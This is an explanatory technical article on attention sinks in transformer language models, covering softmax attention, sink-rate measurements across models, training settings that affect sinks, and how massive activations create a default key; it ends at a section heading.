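# Attention Sinks in Transformer Language Models

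## How softmax attention divides its weight

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the sequence, that receives a large share of a transformer language model's attention whatever the text is about. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing*. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another, so it is odd that so much of it goes to a token with no information to pass on. The sink is often the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, a marker with no meaning of its own that many models place in front of every text.

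In Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, 78.29% of the 16,128 attention heads gave the BOS token an average weight above 0.8 over 170 prompts. Attention heads are the small units that each compute their own pattern of attention, and the percentage that exceeds such a threshold is called the sink rate. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, where they describe it as almost 80% of the model's attention on a typical prompt. The sink rate implies only that the BOS token receives at least about 63% of all attention (0.7829 × 0.8 = 0.626), though the true share may be much higher. Qiu and colleagues measured the share directly in a different model, with 15 billion parameters. They found that the first token received 46.7% of attention across all layers and 83% in one layer, as quoted in *Do New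 Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, a smaller relative of the model above, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to give a high probability to the token that actually follows.

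An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 126 of them in Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer has an attention block, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer's output stays there until a later layer adds its negative. A block whose output is close to zero leaves the token's vector nearly unchanged.

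### Queries, keys and values

An attention block contains many heads working in parallel (128 per layer in Llama 3.1 405B). Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three short vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares token i's query with the keys of the tokens that i can attend to. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the update.

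Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the rule that most models still follow. The score of token j for the query of token i is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into weights,

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢ₁) + exp(zᵢ₂) + … + exp(zᵢᵢ)), for j from 1 to i

and the output of the head is the weighted sum of the values,

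oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

A last matrix maps this output back to the width of the residual stream, where the contributions of all the heads add up.

Dividing by √d keeps the logits from growing too large as d increases. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more dimensions tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are almost zero, which slows training.

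### An example with three tokens

In this example, a head with d = 4 (so √d = 2) processes the sequence "BOS, the, cat", and the query of "cat" is (2, 0, 1, 1). This query and the keys below are invented, but a real head does the same arithmetic.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
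| cat | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, which sum to one. If the values are (0.02, 0.01) for BOS, (2, 0) for "the" and (0, 3) for "cat", the head's output is about (0.25, 0.13). BOS gets 84% of the weight but contributes very little to the output because its value is small.

Lowering all three logits by 10, to −7, −9 and −10, makes every match poor but doesn't change the weights. The exponentials shrink to 0.00091, 0.00012 and 0.00005, but their total shrinks by the same factor, so the weights are still 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Subtracting any constant c from every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(−c), which cancels between numerator and denominator, so softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three logits were −10, each token would get a third of the weight, just as it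 would if all three were +10.

Softmax attention weights sum to one for any finite set of logits, so a head cannot reduce the total weight it assigns when every token matches the query poorly. A token can lose weight only if others gain it.

Modest differences between logits are enough to concentrate most of the weight on one token. For a token to receive 80% of the weight against ten others that share the same logit, its logit must be higher than theirs by about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40. Against a thousand others, the lead must be about 8.3. A hundredfold increase in competitors raises the required lead by only 4.6, but a token whose lead stays fixed will lose share as the text grows.

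### What the causal mask lets each token see

The sums above run only up to token i because the model must predict each token from the ones before it. During training the model processes a whole text at once, so without a restriction it could use the very token it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this with a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity before softmax is applied. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get exactly zero weight.

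In causal attention, only the first token is visible from every position. In a sequence of a thousand tokens, the last is visible only from its own position. Models with sliding-window attention are an exception, because each token can attend to only a fixed number of recent ones. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) contrasts Llama, where the first token always stays in view, with Mistral, where it drops out of view once the window has moved past it.

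The first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single logit always returns a weight of exactly 1, so every head's output for the first token is that token's own value vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for this token, the attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map that is the same for every prompt. Feed-forward blocks do not mix tokens either, so later text cannot change the first token's vector at any layer. When the first token is always BOS, its vector goes through the same sequence of states in every prompt.

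### Normalisation, feed-forward blocks and position

The numbers in the residual stream can become large, and models rescale them at set points. Llama and many models that followed it use root mean square normalisation, or RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of the older layer normalisation. For a vector h with n entries,

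RMSNorm(h)ₖ = gₖ hₖ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

and gₖ is a learned gain for entry k. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries. Zhang and Sennrich left that step out and got comparable results with running times 7% to 64% shorter.

With all gains set to 1, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4, 0, 0) and (30, 40, 0, 0) into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), because it preserves a vector's direction but removes differences in overall size.

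Where the normalisation sits also matters. In the original transformer it came after each addition, so that it rescaled the stream itself. Most current language models are pre-norm: each block normalises a copy of the stream, computes its update from the copy, and adds the update to the stream without normalising it. In symbols, with F for the block,

x becomes x + F(RMSNorm(x))

The residual stream in a pre-norm model can thus carry a very large value through many layers, while each block receives a normalised copy of moderate size. Attention blocks compute queries, keys and values from this copy, so multiplying a token's residual vector by a hundred would leave all three unchanged in the next attention block.

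The feed-forward block takes the normalised vector of one token, maps it to a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original width. The original version used two matrices and, between them, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Llama uses a variant called SwiGLU. It computes two wide projections of the same vector, passes one through a smooth activation function, multiplies the two entry by entry and projects the product back down.

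In attention as described so far, only the mask provides information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a different pattern of sines and cosines to the embedding at each position. Llama instead uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so that the logit for a query and a key reflects how far apart their tokens are.

### Generating text and measuring its quality

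A model generates text one token at a time, and computing attention for each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so their keys and values don't change as the text grows. Software stores them in a KV cache, and at each step the model computes a query, key and value only for the newest token. The cache takes up more memory with every token, in every layer. Engineers who want to generate very long texts therefore have a reason to discard old entries, and the first token's entry is the oldest.

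To judge whether such a change harms a model, researchers usually report perplexity on a sample of text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind guess among four equally likely options. Lower is better. For scale, a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters that Sun and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens reached 10.1 on ordinary web text. Comparisons are fair only between models that divide the same text into the same tokens, and perplexity is an average, so it can hide a failure that affects few tokens.

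### Sinks, default keys and no-ops

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention weight (the aᵢⱼ of the formula) in sentence after sentence, regardless of content. A name that takes 90% of the weight in one sentence because a pronoun refers to it is not a sink, since its weight depends on what the sentence says. A sink head is a head that sends most of its weight to the sink on typical input. The term "attention sink" comes from Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, but Barbero and colleagues recount that Vig and Belinkov had already described the pattern in 2019 under the name "null attention".

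A sink needs a key that matches many different queries to attract weight from them all. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens barely vary from one prompt to the next, and that in a sink head the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this near-constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The sink's key is therefore a default key, one that most queries in the head match when no other key matches better. Each head computes keys with its own matrix, so the same token may have a default key in one head and an ordinary key in another.

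The third term, no-op, describes a head adding almost nothing to the residual stream at a given position. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) uses the term for heads that stay idle until a particular trigger appears. An idle head's weights still sum to one, so its output can be small only if the values it averages are small or cancel out.

The three-token example comes close to the first case. Raising the logit of BOS from 3 to 6 increases its weight from 0.844 to 0.991 and shrinks the output from (0.25, 0.13) to about (0.03, 0.02), which is negligible beside the values of "the" and "cat". Real heads can work the same way. Barbero and colleagues measured the value vectors across a prompt in one head of Google's Gemma 7B and found that the BOS token had the shortest. They call the result an approximate no-op. It is approximate because the BOS value vector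 is short but not zero.

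## Which models have attention sinks, and when they appear in training

Researchers observed attention sinks several times before the phenomenon had a settled name. In 2019, Clark and colleagues examined BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, and found that many heads attended mostly to the separator, a marker that closes each passage of input. The same year, Vig and Belinkov reported null attention in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a causal mask, where the weight went to the first token. Barbero and colleagues, who trace this history, treat the BERT finding as an early observation of the no-op. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the present name in 2023 while trying to generate very long texts with a limited cache.

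Most of this early evidence consisted of pictures of attention maps, which are impractical to inspect across thousands of heads and don't provide a number for comparing models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a numerical measure, and most later work uses it or a close variant.

### The sink rate

The measure starts with a single head. For a text of T tokens, it averages the weight that token k receives from every token able to see it:

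αₖ = (1/(T − k + 1)) × the sum of aᵢₖ for i from k to T

The head counts as having a sink at token k if αₖ exceeds a threshold ε. Counting such heads over all layers gives the rate:

sink rate at token k = (number of heads with αₖ > ε) / (total number of heads)

Gu and colleagues set the threshold ε to 0.3, usually with k = 1 and texts of 64 tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token would receive a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on, which averages to 0.074 over 64 tokens. The threshold is about four times that average.

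They found no principled way to choose the threshold. The measured rate tends to fall as the text gets longer, and it falls faster with a stricter threshold, so they picked a fairly strict threshold at which the rate didn't change much with length. The rate also counts only whether a head's average is above the threshold, so a head that averages 0.31 counts as much as one that averages 0.99, and one that averages 0.29 doesn't count.

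Published sink rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Gu and colleagues report 99.02% for Llama 3 8B at a threshold of 0.3. For its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, Barbero and colleagues report 45.97% at a threshold of 0.8, on different prompts. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports 93.69% for Llama 3.1 8B at 0.3, so most of the gap comes from the measurement method rather than the models. If the prompts made no difference, nearly half of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B would have averages between 0.3 and 0.8.

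Definitions also vary in smaller ways, so differences of a few percentage points between papers mean little. Sun and colleagues count a head if any token in the first half of the text passes the threshold, which includes sinks at later positions. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) leaves out the first 16 queries, because early tokens have few others to attend to and give the first one a large share anyway.

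### Prevalence across inputs and models

The table shows the first-token sink rates that Gu and colleagues measured at a threshold of 0.3. A random-token input is a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The chat versions are the same models after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | – |
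| Mistral 7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 88.34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 92.88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.69% | – | 90.94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 98.85% |

Sinks still appear when the text is nonsense, although Mistral loses more than a fifth of its sink heads. The sink rate hardly changes across the 17 parts of the Pile, a public training corpus that ranges from patents and court opinions to chat logs and mathematics exercises. In Mistral and Llama, the rate falls to zero only when the sequence is a single repeated token, for reasons covered in the next section.

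Instruction tuning barely changes the sink rate in the Llama models and lowers it by nine points in Mistral. Sinks therefore develop during pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

Attention sinks can appear in small models too. Gu and colleagues found them in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters and is the smallest in the Pythia family of research models. Within that family, the sink rate rises with model size. Across families, the rate is a poor guide to quality. Meta's OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size, but do about equally well on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

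A model can have attention sinks even if only some of its layers use attention. Jamba-v0.1 has 32 layers. Four use attention, and the rest are Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state of fixed size. The sink rate across its attention heads is 88.48%.

Within a model, the earliest layers have the weakest sinks. Yang and Song define the layer of sink formation as the first in which at least half of the heads give position one an average attention weight above 0.3. That layer can depend on the prompt. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty.

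### Sink rates in newer models

New models no longer all have high sink rates. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) measured eleven open-weight models at the 0.3 threshold. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B scored between 86% and 90%. Qwen3.5, which Alibaba built with gated attention, scored close to zero, as did GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that gives each head a learned sink logit. Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 scored in between. These models normalise their queries and keys or cap their logits, which makes it harder for one token's logit to far exceed the others.

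The near-zero scores of Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B mean different things. In Qwen3.5, a gate lets a head shrink its output directly. In GPT-OSS, the learned slot can absorb weight in place of the first token, and a sink rate computed at the first token doesn't count that weight. The definition used here includes learned slots, so GPT-OSS still has attention sinks.

First-token sinks persist in other recent designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports attention maps from a model by the Chinese company MiniMax in which many heads gave the first token a non-trivial share of attention, even where the mechanism that selects which tokens to read was not forced to include it. The appendix with this finding gives no sink rate, so the model can't be compared directly with the others. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from another Chinese developer, combines gated attention with layers that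 don't use softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that Kimi K3's technical report includes benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Outsiders can't compute the sink rate for models with closed weights.

### When sinks form during training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from scratch to observe how sinks appear. Their standard model has ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps of one million tokens each, making about four passes over a sample of five billion tokens. There is no sink in the first thousand steps. It emerges between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and keeps growing, reaching a final rate of 18.18%, or about 15 of the 80 heads. That is far below the rates of released models, which makes the standard run a sensitive baseline because a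 change in the recipe can raise or lower the rate.

Lower learning rates delay the sink and weaken it. Because a lower rate moves the parameters less at each step, Gu and colleagues gave slower runs more steps, keeping the product of learning rate and steps constant across four runs. The sink rate was 23.44% at a peak learning rate of 0.0008 and 10,000 steps, 16.81% at 0.0002 and 40,000 steps, and 6.29% at 0.0001 and 80,000 steps. The run at 0.0001 also had the lowest validation loss of the four (3.67, against 3.79 at 0.0008), so a model can have fewer sinks and still predict text better. Batch size made no clear difference to the sink.

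Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, has a larger effect. Without it the sink rate was 15.20%. At the standard setting of 0.1 it was 18.18%, and at 0.5 it reached 41.08%, though the loss also rose, from 3.72 without weight decay to 3.80 at 0.5. Beyond that the model stopped training properly, and at 5.0 the loss was 5.24 and the sink was gone.

The amount of training data also affects whether a sink forms. Gu and colleagues cut the sample from five billion tokens to as few as 50 million and kept the number of steps the same. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate never rose above 1%. They attribute this to the shortage of data and not to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. The evidence for ruling out overfitting is thin, because the small-data runs began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, just when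 a sink would have started to form.

Sun and colleagues repeated part of this work at a more realistic scale. Their baseline is a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003 that decays to a tenth of that value. Each other run changes one setting. The optimiser, AdamW, scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. Raising the optimiser's β₂ setting makes that average change more slowly.

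| Run | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% |
| Peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% |
| Peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% |
| Peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% |
| β₂ raised from 0.95 to 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% |
| Learning rate held constant after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% |
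| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% |

In most rows, a better perplexity goes with a higher sink rate, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink rate is a robust proxy for how healthy the optimisation was. But the run with a constant learning rate has more sinks than the baseline and a clearly worse perplexity, even though they list it among the favourable configurations. This matches the 60-million-parameter runs, where a high learning rate produced sinks whether or not the loss was good.

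The sink rate can help an engineer compare two runs of the same model, but it has little use beyond that and is not a reliable way to compare different designs. When Sun and colleagues replaced the SwiGLU feed-forward block with an older type, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 69.3% while the perplexity stayed at 10.1. The rate also changes with the width of each head and the length of the training texts, which later sections cover.

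These correlations don't show whether an early sink helps training or merely accompanies it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* tests this with two methods that make the sink form sooner. One removes the loss for predicting a word from the BOS token, so that BOS only has to serve as a sink. The other reserves some channels of the residual stream for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. Models trained either way formed sinks earlier and outperformed an ordinary transformer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but both methods change more than the sink's timing, and those other changes could explain the improvement.

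The training objective may matter more than any of these settings. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that, in models of about one million parameters, changing the objective removed almost all of the sink without any change to the architecture. But models this small are a weak guide to large ones. Gated attention did not reduce the sink in the same experiments, although it reliably does so in models thousands of times larger.

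### What fixes the position of the sink

Gu and colleagues tested whether the first token becomes the sink only because every later token can attend to it. They changed the start of each training sequence for their 60-million-parameter model, replacing early tokens with random ones in some runs and putting the same token in the same position in every sequence in others.

| Start of each training sequence | Sink rate, token 1 | Sink rate, token 2 | Sink rate, token 3 |
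|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random first token | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random second token | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
| Same token always first | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same token always second | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
| Same token always third | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

A random first token makes a better sink than a real word. This makes sense if a sink should carry no information, because a model that uses a real first word as its sink still needs that word for its predictions. With two random tokens, the sink moved to the second, which is harder to explain because the first was just as visible and meaningless as before.

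In the last three rows, a constant token attracts a sink in about 70% of heads wherever it is placed, and the first token no longer acts as one. When the constant token is third, the two tokens before it cannot attend to it, but this hardly matters in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. A sink token seems to have to be visible to almost all the others, and among the tokens that meet this condition, the sink forms on the one that is easiest for the model to recognise.

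Two changes to the attention pattern support this. In prefix language modelling, the model reads the first few tokens with attention in both directions and learns to predict only what follows. With a prefix of five tokens, the model still formed a sink on a single token per sequence, but it could be any of the five. With sliding-window attention, the first token was the sink as long as it was inside the window. For later tokens, whose windows no longer included it, the oldest token in the window did not become the sink. Being first in the window doesn't distinguish a token, since every token is first in some window. With small windows, no sink formed.

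Position encodings provide the cue in GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions one and five in the finished model, the sink rate fell from 62.28% to 1.44% at the first token and was 57.63% at the fifth. They ran this test on repeated tokens, which differed only in their position vectors. They also trained their small model with six kinds of position encoding, including none, and every version developed a sink at the first token. The version without any encoding had a sink rate of 20.35%, slightly higher than the version with rotary embeddings. The causal mask alone is enough to mark the first token, as the next section explains.

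### BOS tokens and document packing

A constant token readily becomes a sink, so attention sinks depend heavily on how developers use the BOS token in training. Because documents vary in length, developers usually join them end to end, with a marker at each boundary, and cut the result into chunks of equal size. Most chunks then start in the middle of a document. With plain causal attention, a token can attend to unrelated documents earlier in its chunk. Some developers prevent this with document masking, which restricts each token's attention to its own document.

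Barbero and colleagues compared these arrangements in models of 120 million parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens in chunks of 2,048. They tested the models with and without a BOS token before the text.

| Training arrangement | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking, no BOS | text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| No masking, BOS first in every chunk | BOS + text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
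| No masking, BOS first in every chunk | text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document masking, no BOS | text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document masking, BOS before each document | BOS + text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Document masking, BOS before each document | text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Document masking, BOS first in every chunk | BOS + text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document masking, BOS first in every chunk | text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

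A model trained without a BOS token uses whatever token comes first as its sink, while one trained with BOS at the start of every chunk relies entirely on BOS. If BOS is then removed, the sink disappears and the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900 that makes the model useless.

The rest of the table shows that a language model can work without a sink. The model with document masking and no BOS token has a sink in only 28% of its heads, and its loss is as low as any other model's. The two models that broke down were missing something that had been in every training sequence, so they had never learned to work without it.

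*What Makes Position Zero Special?* compares several released models with and without BOS, on texts of up to 64 tokens. Without BOS, the sink in Mistral 7B (version 0.3) almost disappears, falling from 87.45% to 1.87%, yet the model's loss improves slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The paper's explanation is that Mistral's sliding window often excluded BOS during training, so the model had to learn to work without it.

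Without BOS, Llama 3.1 8B's sink rate falls only from 93.69% to 89.40%, and its loss rises from 2.66 to 2.79. Nearly all of the change in sink rate is in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rates with and without BOS are 95.39% and 95.35%, because by then the first word of the text has become the sink. Meta trained the Llama 3 models with document masking, so their training data probably included many chunks that began mid-document, with no BOS they could attend to. The closest match in the table above is the models trained with document masking and a BOS before each document, which also keep a sink at the first token and perform almost as well without BOS.

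### Sinks at other tokens and in image models

Sinks also form away from the start of a text, most often on full stops and line breaks. Gu and colleagues note that the words involved vary by model and have no fixed position, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* cites earlier work in which suppressing these later sinks improved performance. Sinks also occur in models that process images. Vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, develop a few tokens with unusually large vectors, and according to *BOS Summary* (2026), designers responded by adding spare "register" tokens to take over that role. In models that combine images and text, sinks appear on patches with little content, some originating in the image encoder and others in the language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds them in Gemma 4, Pixtral 12B and models built on Qwen3,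 but classes three other models as free of sinks. The first position is special only where a causal mask makes it so. Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by removing noise in steps, has no such mask, and according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), its strongest sink is at the first position less than 0.1% of the time.

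## How a model turns its first token into a default key

In Llama-style models, the first token becomes a sink after an early layer writes a few very large numbers into its residual vector. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), and loosely defined them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the residual stream. For a short prompt in Llama 2 7B, the residual stream at a middle layer has about 40,000 values, and at most four meet this definition. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

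Massive activations always appear in the same few channels of a given model. In Llama 2 7B they are in channels 1415 and 2533, and in Llama 2 13B they are in channels 2100 and 4743. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who ran the seven-billion-parameter training experiments described in the previous section, worked out how released Llama and Qwen models produce these activations and how they lead to a default key.

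### A fixed map and a quadratic amplifier

The process starts with the fixed linear map to which the causal mask reduces attention for the first token. If h is the token's normalised vector, the whole attention block computes

attention(h) = W h, where W is the sum over heads of (output matrix × value matrix)

For later tokens, the output also depends on the text before them. Training can therefore shape W to turn almost any vector in first position towards one particular direction, without doing so when the same word appears later.

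An early feed-forward block then amplifies this direction. The SwiGLU block computes

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that, for the tokens that acquire massive activations in Llama 2 7B, it hardly alters its input at all. Without SiLU, the block multiplies one linear function of h by another, so its output in channel k is a quadratic function,

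FFN(h)ₖ ≈ hᵀ Sₖ h

where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue λₖ of this matrix is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Only its eigenvector s then matters, and the formula reduces to

FFN(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

The vector s is the trigger direction and has length 1. Without the learned gains, a normalised vector with n entries has length √n, so the output equals λₖ n cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. Llama 2 7B has n = 4,096. If λₖ is set to 1 for illustration, a vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with s and gives an output of about 1, while a vector with a cosine of 0.8 gives an output of about 2,621.

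All the affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction, so a token that points along it sets them all off at once. The ratios between their values stay nearly fixed because they depend on the eigenvalues, which are part of the model's weights.

### How massive activations persist and disappear

The feed-forward block that writes the massive activations is in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, layer 4 of Llama 2 13B, and layer 7 of Qwen3 8B. The residual stream is a running sum, and later blocks change these channels by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the massive activations remain almost constant through most of the network.

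Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the large values in the first token's vector by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, most of this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer. Without the cancellation, the final normalisation would shrink everything else in the vector to almost nothing, and the model could hardly use it to predict the second token.

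### From huge values to a constant key

Attention blocks never receive the massive activations at full size, because RMSNorm rescales each token's vector first. Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured the two largest values in Llama 2 7B over 100 sequences and found averages of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. If the other 4,094 channels are small enough to ignore, the root mean square of the vector is

√((2,556.8² + 1,507.0²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

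Dividing by this number turns the two massive activations into 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. The vector's information about the word itself is now negligible next to these two numbers, which are nearly the same in every prompt.

The two values vary a little, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the corresponding mean, as one would expect if the two values grow and shrink together. RMSNorm removes differences in overall size, so it would remove most of this variation too.

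A head computes its key by multiplying the normalised vector by its key matrix. With only two channels that matter, and the learned gains absorbed into the matrix, the result is

k ≈ 55.1 w₁₄₁₅ − 32.5 w₂₅₃₃

where w₁₄₁₅ and w₂₅₃₃ are the rows of the key matrix for those two channels. The key is therefore almost the same whichever word comes first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head, out of 128 in Llama 2 7B. A head becomes a sink head if its queries mostly point towards its own version of this key.

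The value vector is also nearly constant, because it comes from the same normalised input. In Llama 2 7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues separated out the part of the attention output that comes from tokens with massive activations. This part was nearly identical at every position in the text and very similar across inputs, so these tokens in effect add a fixed bias to the attention output.

### Which tokens acquire massive activations

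Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every item in a model's vocabulary in first position and checked whether it acquired massive activations. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of items did. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 items (99.77%) did. The same items rarely acquired them in later positions. The exceptions in first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

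Full stops, line breaks and a few other tokens can acquire massive activations later in a text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues sorted models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters and words such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

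Delimiters can acquire massive activations by a similar route. Their embeddings are closely aligned with the learned gains of RMSNorm, so normalisation leaves them with unusually large vectors. In many heads in the earliest layers, delimiters then attend mostly to themselves, whatever text comes before them. A token that attends almost entirely to itself is processed much like the first token, which can attend only to itself. The attention block acts on it as an almost fixed linear map, which can turn it towards the trigger direction. This explains why a full stop can acquire massive activations, but it doesn't obviously explain why only the first one does in Llama 2 7B.

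Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that models use these tokens because overwriting them loses little information. A full stop carries little meaning, and in the layers before the massive activations appear, other tokens can copy whatever meaning it has. The first token also has the advantage of being visible from every position. These reasons are plausible, but Sun and colleagues inferred them from where massive activations appear, not from an experiment.

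### How a short key wins

In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a far longer residual vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values, so the length of its keys does not explain the attention it receives. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, GPT-2 Large, Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B, most clearly for the values.

The logit depends on both length and angle:

z = |q| |k| cos θ / √d

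where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and the key and θ is the angle between them. For the first token, the product of the lengths is comparatively small, but the cosine is much larger than for other tokens.

In this invented example, a head has d = 4, so √d = 2. The sink's key is (2, 1, 0, 0), with a length of 2.24. Two ordinary tokens, A and B, have the keys (−2, 4, 0, 4) and (0, −4, 4, 2), each with a length of 6. Every query starts with the same two numbers, 4 and 2, and the last two depend on the attending token. Each cell gives the logit and then the weight.

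| Query | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 5, 0.936 | 2, 0.047 | 1, 0.017 |
| (4, 2, −1, 2) | 5, 0.731 | 4, 0.269 | −4, 0.000 |
| (4, 2, 0, 4) | 5, 0.047 | 8, 0.952 | 0, 0.000 |

The first query has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the sink's key, but only 0.13 with A's and 0.07 with B's. The sink gets 94% of the weight even though the other keys are more than twice as long. Its logit is 5 in every row because its key matches only the part that all the queries share. Another token gets more weight than the sink only if its key matches the rest of the query well enough to raise its logit above 5, as A's does in the last row.

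Averages over all heads in Llama 2 7B look similar. Once massive activations have appeared, many attention logits between ordinary tokens are negative, while those for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. A token with a slightly positive logit receives most of the attention weight when the other logits are well below zero.

### Zeroing the values and fixing them at their mean

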